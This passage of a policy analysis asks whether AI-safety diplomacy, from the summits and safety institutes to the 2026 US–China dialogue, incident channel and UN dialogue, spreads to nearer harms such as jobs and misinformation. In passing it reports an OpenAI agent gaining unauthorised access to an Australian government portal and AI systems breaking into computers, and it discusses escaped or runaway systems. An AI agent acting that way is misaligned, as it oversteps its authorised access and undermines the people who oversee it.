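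The G7, a group of large rich democracies, is a rough comparison. According to Lawfare, its statements on AI moved over a decade from early enthusiasm to growing concern about safety and back to talk of prosperity. Its members came to focus less on safety even though the G7 hadn't begun with catastrophic risk. Commentary in *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* links the divisions in Paris to competition between states and to DeepSeek-R1, a powerful Chinese model whose developer had released its weights a few weeks before. Those pressures would have existed even if Sunak had chosen a different agenda for Bletchley.

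### Why the summits are a weak test

Four summits are a small sample, and much more than their subject changed between them. Each host had its own aims. Britain wanted to lead on AI safety, France wanted investment, and India wanted poorer countries to have access to the technology. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Nobody can separate the effect of the opening theme from these changes, and no parallel series of summits began with jobs to provide a comparison.

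The signatures are also hard to interpret. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* reports that Britain at first gave no reason for refusing to sign in Paris. A government spokesman then said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. The United States objected to too much regulation. The wider agenda therefore lost one government that wanted more on security and another that wanted fewer rules, much as adding an issue to a negotiation can prevent a deal.

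China's record is also mixed. It agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but it wasn't among the ten countries and the EU that met AI companies on the second day to discuss testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The leaders of that same group later signed the Seoul Declaration. Concern about catastrophic risk brought the United States and China into one general statement, but the practical work began among the United States and its allies and partners.

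All the governments could sign again in New Delhi because the declaration required almost nothing of them. It had more than three times as many signatures as Bletchley's, but that is a poor measure of the summit's success. The laboratory experiments on climate thresholds found that groups could set ambitious targets and then contribute very little, and the summit declarations don't set any targets.

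### The safety institutes under new names

Officials' actions between the summits are better evidence than the declarations ministers signed. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own the same week. In Seoul, leaders said they aimed to connect such bodies in an international network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members.

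The network chose synthetic content as one of its first subjects, and governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on it. This is probably the strongest sign of spillover in the series, because institutes whose mandate centred on dangerous capabilities put early effort into distinguishing fakes from genuine images. Another possible explanation is Biden's executive order of October 2023, which already required American officials to work on synthetic content. His government wanted to address both kinds of risk.

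The institutes then changed names and priorities. Britain's became the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit closed. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute still tests advanced models, studies how well chatbots change people's political views, and shares the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

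In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with companies to test their models, evaluating risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and assessing foreign AI systems. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. In a 2025 exercise, they tested in several languages whether AI agents could be misused for fraud or would leak sensitive information.

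The British and American bodies and the network have dropped "safety" from their names, but the testing continues, so governments have abandoned the subject less than the declarations suggest. The nearer harms that the institutes still work on are those that officials can treat as crime or security matters and can detect by testing a model. Fraud and synthetic images meet both conditions. Tests can detect bias, but the British government chose to exclude it. Job losses meet neither condition, and a government couldn't learn from the institutes' work how to help people who lose their jobs to AI.

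### The next summit in Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the CERN physics laboratory, is in charge of shaping it. The summit's two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which would restore a word that governments left out in New Delhi. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and hopes it will lead to lasting partnerships, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

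The organisers haven't named work or catastrophic risk as a priority. Misinformation may be more likely to become one. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries, listed disinformation, arbitrary surveillance and the weakening of institutions among AI's threats. He also wants developing countries to take a full part. Early talks between Switzerland and India have covered trustworthy infrastructure, data governance and access to computing power, according to the Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties, Trustworthy Technology Takes Centre Stage* (2026).

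The Geneva summit will also compete with more meetings than Bletchley did. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists a G7 summit with AI executives, a new UN dialogue and several other international meetings on AI within about six weeks in 2026. Governments that want to discuss jobs or weapons can choose among several forums, and may see less reason to put everything into one declaration. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

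The Swiss government settled its priorities in August 2026, a month before Coxon's resignation brought extinction back into the news, but it deliberately left room for later developments. If governments use that room to address loss of control, it will be worth watching whether they also put misinformation back in the declaration.

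## The US–China talks and the UN dialogue of 2026

As the summits turned towards growth and investment, governments opened two other forums on AI. The United States and China agreed to talk about the technology's dangers, and in July the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The US–China talks are the closest yet to the first step in the spillover argument, because two rivals agreed to cooperate on dangers that threaten both. The UN dialogue is open to every member state, and its mandate has included nearer harms from the beginning. If spillover is under way, the US–China talks should start to cover nearer harms or help the UN process along.

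### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results, which range from tariff cuts to two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. The seventh item creates a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel through which the governments can contact each other about AI incidents. The White House published its own version, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese one. They differ in only a few words:

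| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | No mention |

The American name reflects Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound "fake", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says he signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The US government now uses "SI" for programs that sort job applications as well as ones that might escape human control. So although the name suggests that the governments planned to discuss machines far more capable than people,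 it is not evidence that either accepts the extinction framing.

Neither text defines an incident. Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. In June, according to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If an American company's agent did the same in China, officials there could mistake it for an attack by the American government, and a quick warning over the channel might stop them from retaliating.

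In a speech in New York on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

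### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. They discussed AI, which could count as the exchange they had promised. Prokerala had taken the promise to refer to this meeting, and Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue. It is less certain that experts compared testing methods, as Bessent had expected. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel, though officials could have met without publicity.

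The two sides described the results differently. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In Xinhua's version, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's version is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention military AI.

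Bessent's wording is also ambiguous. In remarks quoted in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), he said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but he ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions". A navy that let software shoot down small drones would break a rule requiring human involvement in any military decision, but perhaps not a ban on autonomy in major actions. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

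In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the two countries have extended that principle to other military decisions within two years, despite a change of US president. This would be a real, if vague, case of cooperation spreading from one military danger to others. But those dangers are much more closely related to each other than military AI is to jobs.

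### Why the two governments started talking

Public alarm was high when Xi arrived in Washington. Coxon had resigned earlier that month, and another safety researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" over the next decade at 10 per cent, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This timing alone does not show that fear of extinction brought the two leaders together.

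Coxon's warning can't have caused the agreement to hold talks, because it came four months later. Trump and Xi agreed to government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, as China's foreign ministry confirmed on gov.cn. By July, officials were planning to hold them in September, before Xi's visit, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Earlier warnings about extinction may have contributed to the agreement, but there were more immediate reasons.

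Public alarm more plausibly influenced the incident channel. Berkowitz reports that Bessent concentrated on the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, when Coxon's resignation was still in the news. However, AI systems had broken into real computers over the summer, which gave both governments a reason to want such a channel even if they dismissed the risk of extinction.

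In public statements, both governments treated warnings of extinction as a trick to help their rival. According to ChinaTechNews, Trump called the existential fears a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "fearmongering" to give the United States one. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that extinction framing will unite states, although the rhetoric had cooled by the time of the summit.

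Leaders can also respond to a fear that their voters have but they don't share. A Chinese commentator named Chen, quoted in Asia Times, called Trump's approach to China a tactical manoeuvre before the November midterm elections. He predicted that Washington's strategy of containing China would become more obvious after the vote. New chip restrictions followed within two weeks. But Trump still discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen, when he no longer had an electoral reason to.

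Cyberattacks offer a stronger explanation. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a commentary published the day before the leaders met in Beijing, points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Chinese models were likely to match them soon. Treasury Secretary Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale.

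Analysts told ABC News that both countries also have reason to fear terrorists who use AI. At the White House, Xi asked the two sides to prevent AI's "misuse and abuse", according to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Such dangers can be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival. The talks are therefore better evidence of cooperation against catastrophic risk than of the effect of extinction framing.

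Trade also helped. Officials discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent had already ranked planned talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the May visit, alongside trade and investment. Negotiators who were already meeting about tariffs could easily add AI to their agenda. If this was spillover, it ran from trade to AI safety, but the hopeful argument depends on spillover from AI safety to other issues.

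### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN process is older than the US–China dialogue. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, member states promised to protect children online, address misinformation and uphold human rights in digital technology. They also agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals. Each year they assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but they don't tell governments what policies to adopt. They present their report to the dialogue, which first met on 6 and 7 July 2026.

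The resolution that set up the dialogue gave it a broad agenda that includes safe and trustworthy systems, poorer countries' lack of access to AI, human rights, human oversight, and the technology's social and economic effects. Job losses belong under social and economic effects, while misinformation and harm to children fit under several headings. The panel can also examine bias and privacy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* no longer covers.

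On the other hand, the UN process excludes military AI, so the dialogue could not have produced the understanding that Bessent described in Shenzhen. Its broad mandate allows delegates to discuss workers replaced by software or children harmed by chatbots, but it can't oblige any government to help them. Under the resolution, the chairs summarise the discussion, and governments don't try to agree on priorities until around the second session, in New York in 2027.

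The American government has been hostile to this process. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, but the United States, whose government has the most influence over the leading AI companies, voted against.

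The American opposition came months before Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI, so the bilateral talks did not cause it, and they have not visibly softened it. China takes part in both the bilateral talks and the UN dialogue, but the United States has embraced only the bilateral talks, where it faces a single rival and no majority can outvote it.

### Whether nearer harms entered the bilateral talks

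Neither the American nor the Chinese version of the September agreement on AI mentions jobs or misinformation, nor does Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said after the Washington visit that the leaders had agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Misuse could include faked videos of politicians, but the wording is broad and he gave no examples.

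*共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), an article on the Chinese state-run economic news site 中国经济网, goes further. It praises the dialogue and lists false information, leaks of personal data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse among AI's growing risks. But the topics it proposes for the two countries to discuss are the limits of the technology's use, the control of systems, malicious risks and sudden emergencies. Even this supportive article uses nearer harms to explain why AI needs governing, then proposes an agenda made up mostly of other issues.

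The two countries do cooperate on one nearer harm, fraud. In Shenzhen, Xi said joint work against telecommunications and online fraud had produced good results and could go deeper. Criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice or write convincing messages, so this work may well protect people from harmful uses of AI. But Xi grouped fraud with drugs and illegal immigration, as a matter for the police, and brought up AI separately. Nothing in Xinhua's account connects this cooperation with fear of an AI catastrophe.

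The dialogue could still widen. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, suggests organising it around the categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report places influence and manipulation under misuse, and the labour market under systemic risks. If officials adopted the whole scheme, it would cover both nearer harms without their having to negotiate a new list. But they could just as easily adopt only the parts on weapons and cyberattacks.

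Some of the same people have spoken or appeared at both the US–China and UN processes, but the two have fewer commitments in common. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI, and the next day OpenAI's Sam Altman attended the White House state dinner for Xi. That Saturday, China's vice-president told the UN that countries should develop AI for good and put people first. But China's list of September's outcomes does not mention the UN's work on AI. The UN dialogue session had ended more than two months before that list appeared, so delegates could not have responded to it.

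### Chips and the limits of shared danger

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips from American companies such as Nvidia, according to BigGo Finance. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, and the two leaders made no breakthrough on export controls.

The two governments appear to have cooperated only where they shared a danger. Both would suffer if a runaway system attacked their banks, so they agreed to warn each other, but only the United States gains if Chinese laboratories fall behind. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News after the September summit that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

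The rule is better evidence of rivalry than of how the two governments treat nearer harms, though. Access to chips is a source of power, and a government could refuse to share it while agreeing to label deepfakes. The rule is also not a sign that talks on AI safety had failed, since officials must have prepared it well before the leaders met, and Xi went ahead with the meeting anyway. Both governments apparently kept the chip dispute separate from the talks on AI's dangers.

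That separation protects the incident channel, since a quarrel over exports doesn't cut off warnings about an escaped system. But it also rules out the most obvious bargain for issue linkage, because the United States won't trade its most valuable concession. Chen says that access to technology and looser export controls are what China really wants. If Washington offered some access to chips in return for promises about covert AI campaigns in elections, it might get them, but it has shown no interest in such an exchange.

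### What the narrow agenda made possible and whom it left out

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) had recommended much the same separation in July, in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They argued that the talks should be a modest exchange of technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems, and should leave out export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. They also wanted each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, since a 2024 meeting in Geneva had stalled.

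Their argument is plausible. American and Chinese officials can agree that nobody should use a model to shut down a power station, because neither has to accept the other's political system. Misinformation is harder to agree on, because a Chinese official might count criticism of the Communist Party as false information, and an American one might count Chinese state media as an influence campaign. Putting misinformation on the agenda could have turned the first meeting into an exchange of accusations.

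But neither government is known to have asked to include misinformation or jobs, so there is no sign that narrowing the agenda prevented a dispute over them. A simpler explanation is that neither government wanted to discuss those topics with the other, and their shared fear of cyberattacks gave them no reason to.

The countries and groups that do care about nearer harms had no seat in Shenzhen. They include the about 40 countries represented by a Swiss minister who named disinformation among AI's threats in July. Trade unions and child protection groups were also absent, though they can at least try to influence a UN process. If the United States and China settle on methods for testing advanced models, companies around the world may follow them. A country worried about election deepfakes in its own language would then depend on tests that two other governments designed for different dangers.

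Still, this exclusion doesn't show that the bilateral talks crowded out the UN dialogue. The dialogue met in July as planned, and its panel has its own mandate. To show that the talks did crowd it out, we would need evidence that officials, money or political attention moved from Geneva to Washington and Shenzhen. The American government had already turned away from the UN process, and might have ignored its work on nearer harms even if Trump and Xi had never mentioned AI.

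It is also very early. By early December, barely ten weeks had passed since the governments published their agreement at the end of September, and the UN panel had completed one annual cycle. Members of the ozone treaty took seven years to get from the first proposal on HFCs to an amendment. Much of diplomats' work in the first months of a dialogue, such as finding out who on the other side can answer a technical question, wouldn't appear in a public statement even if it later helped with other problems.

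Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in December, but they seem unlikely to issue a statement about workers there. A nearer harm is more likely to enter the talks through the incident channel, because the two governments haven't published a definition of an incident. The Strategic Foresight Group already lists mass persuasion, along with cyberattacks, among four extreme risks. The channel is meant for runaway systems, but it would also become useful against misinformation if American officials used it to ask about a flood of AI-made videos before an election and Chinese officials answered.
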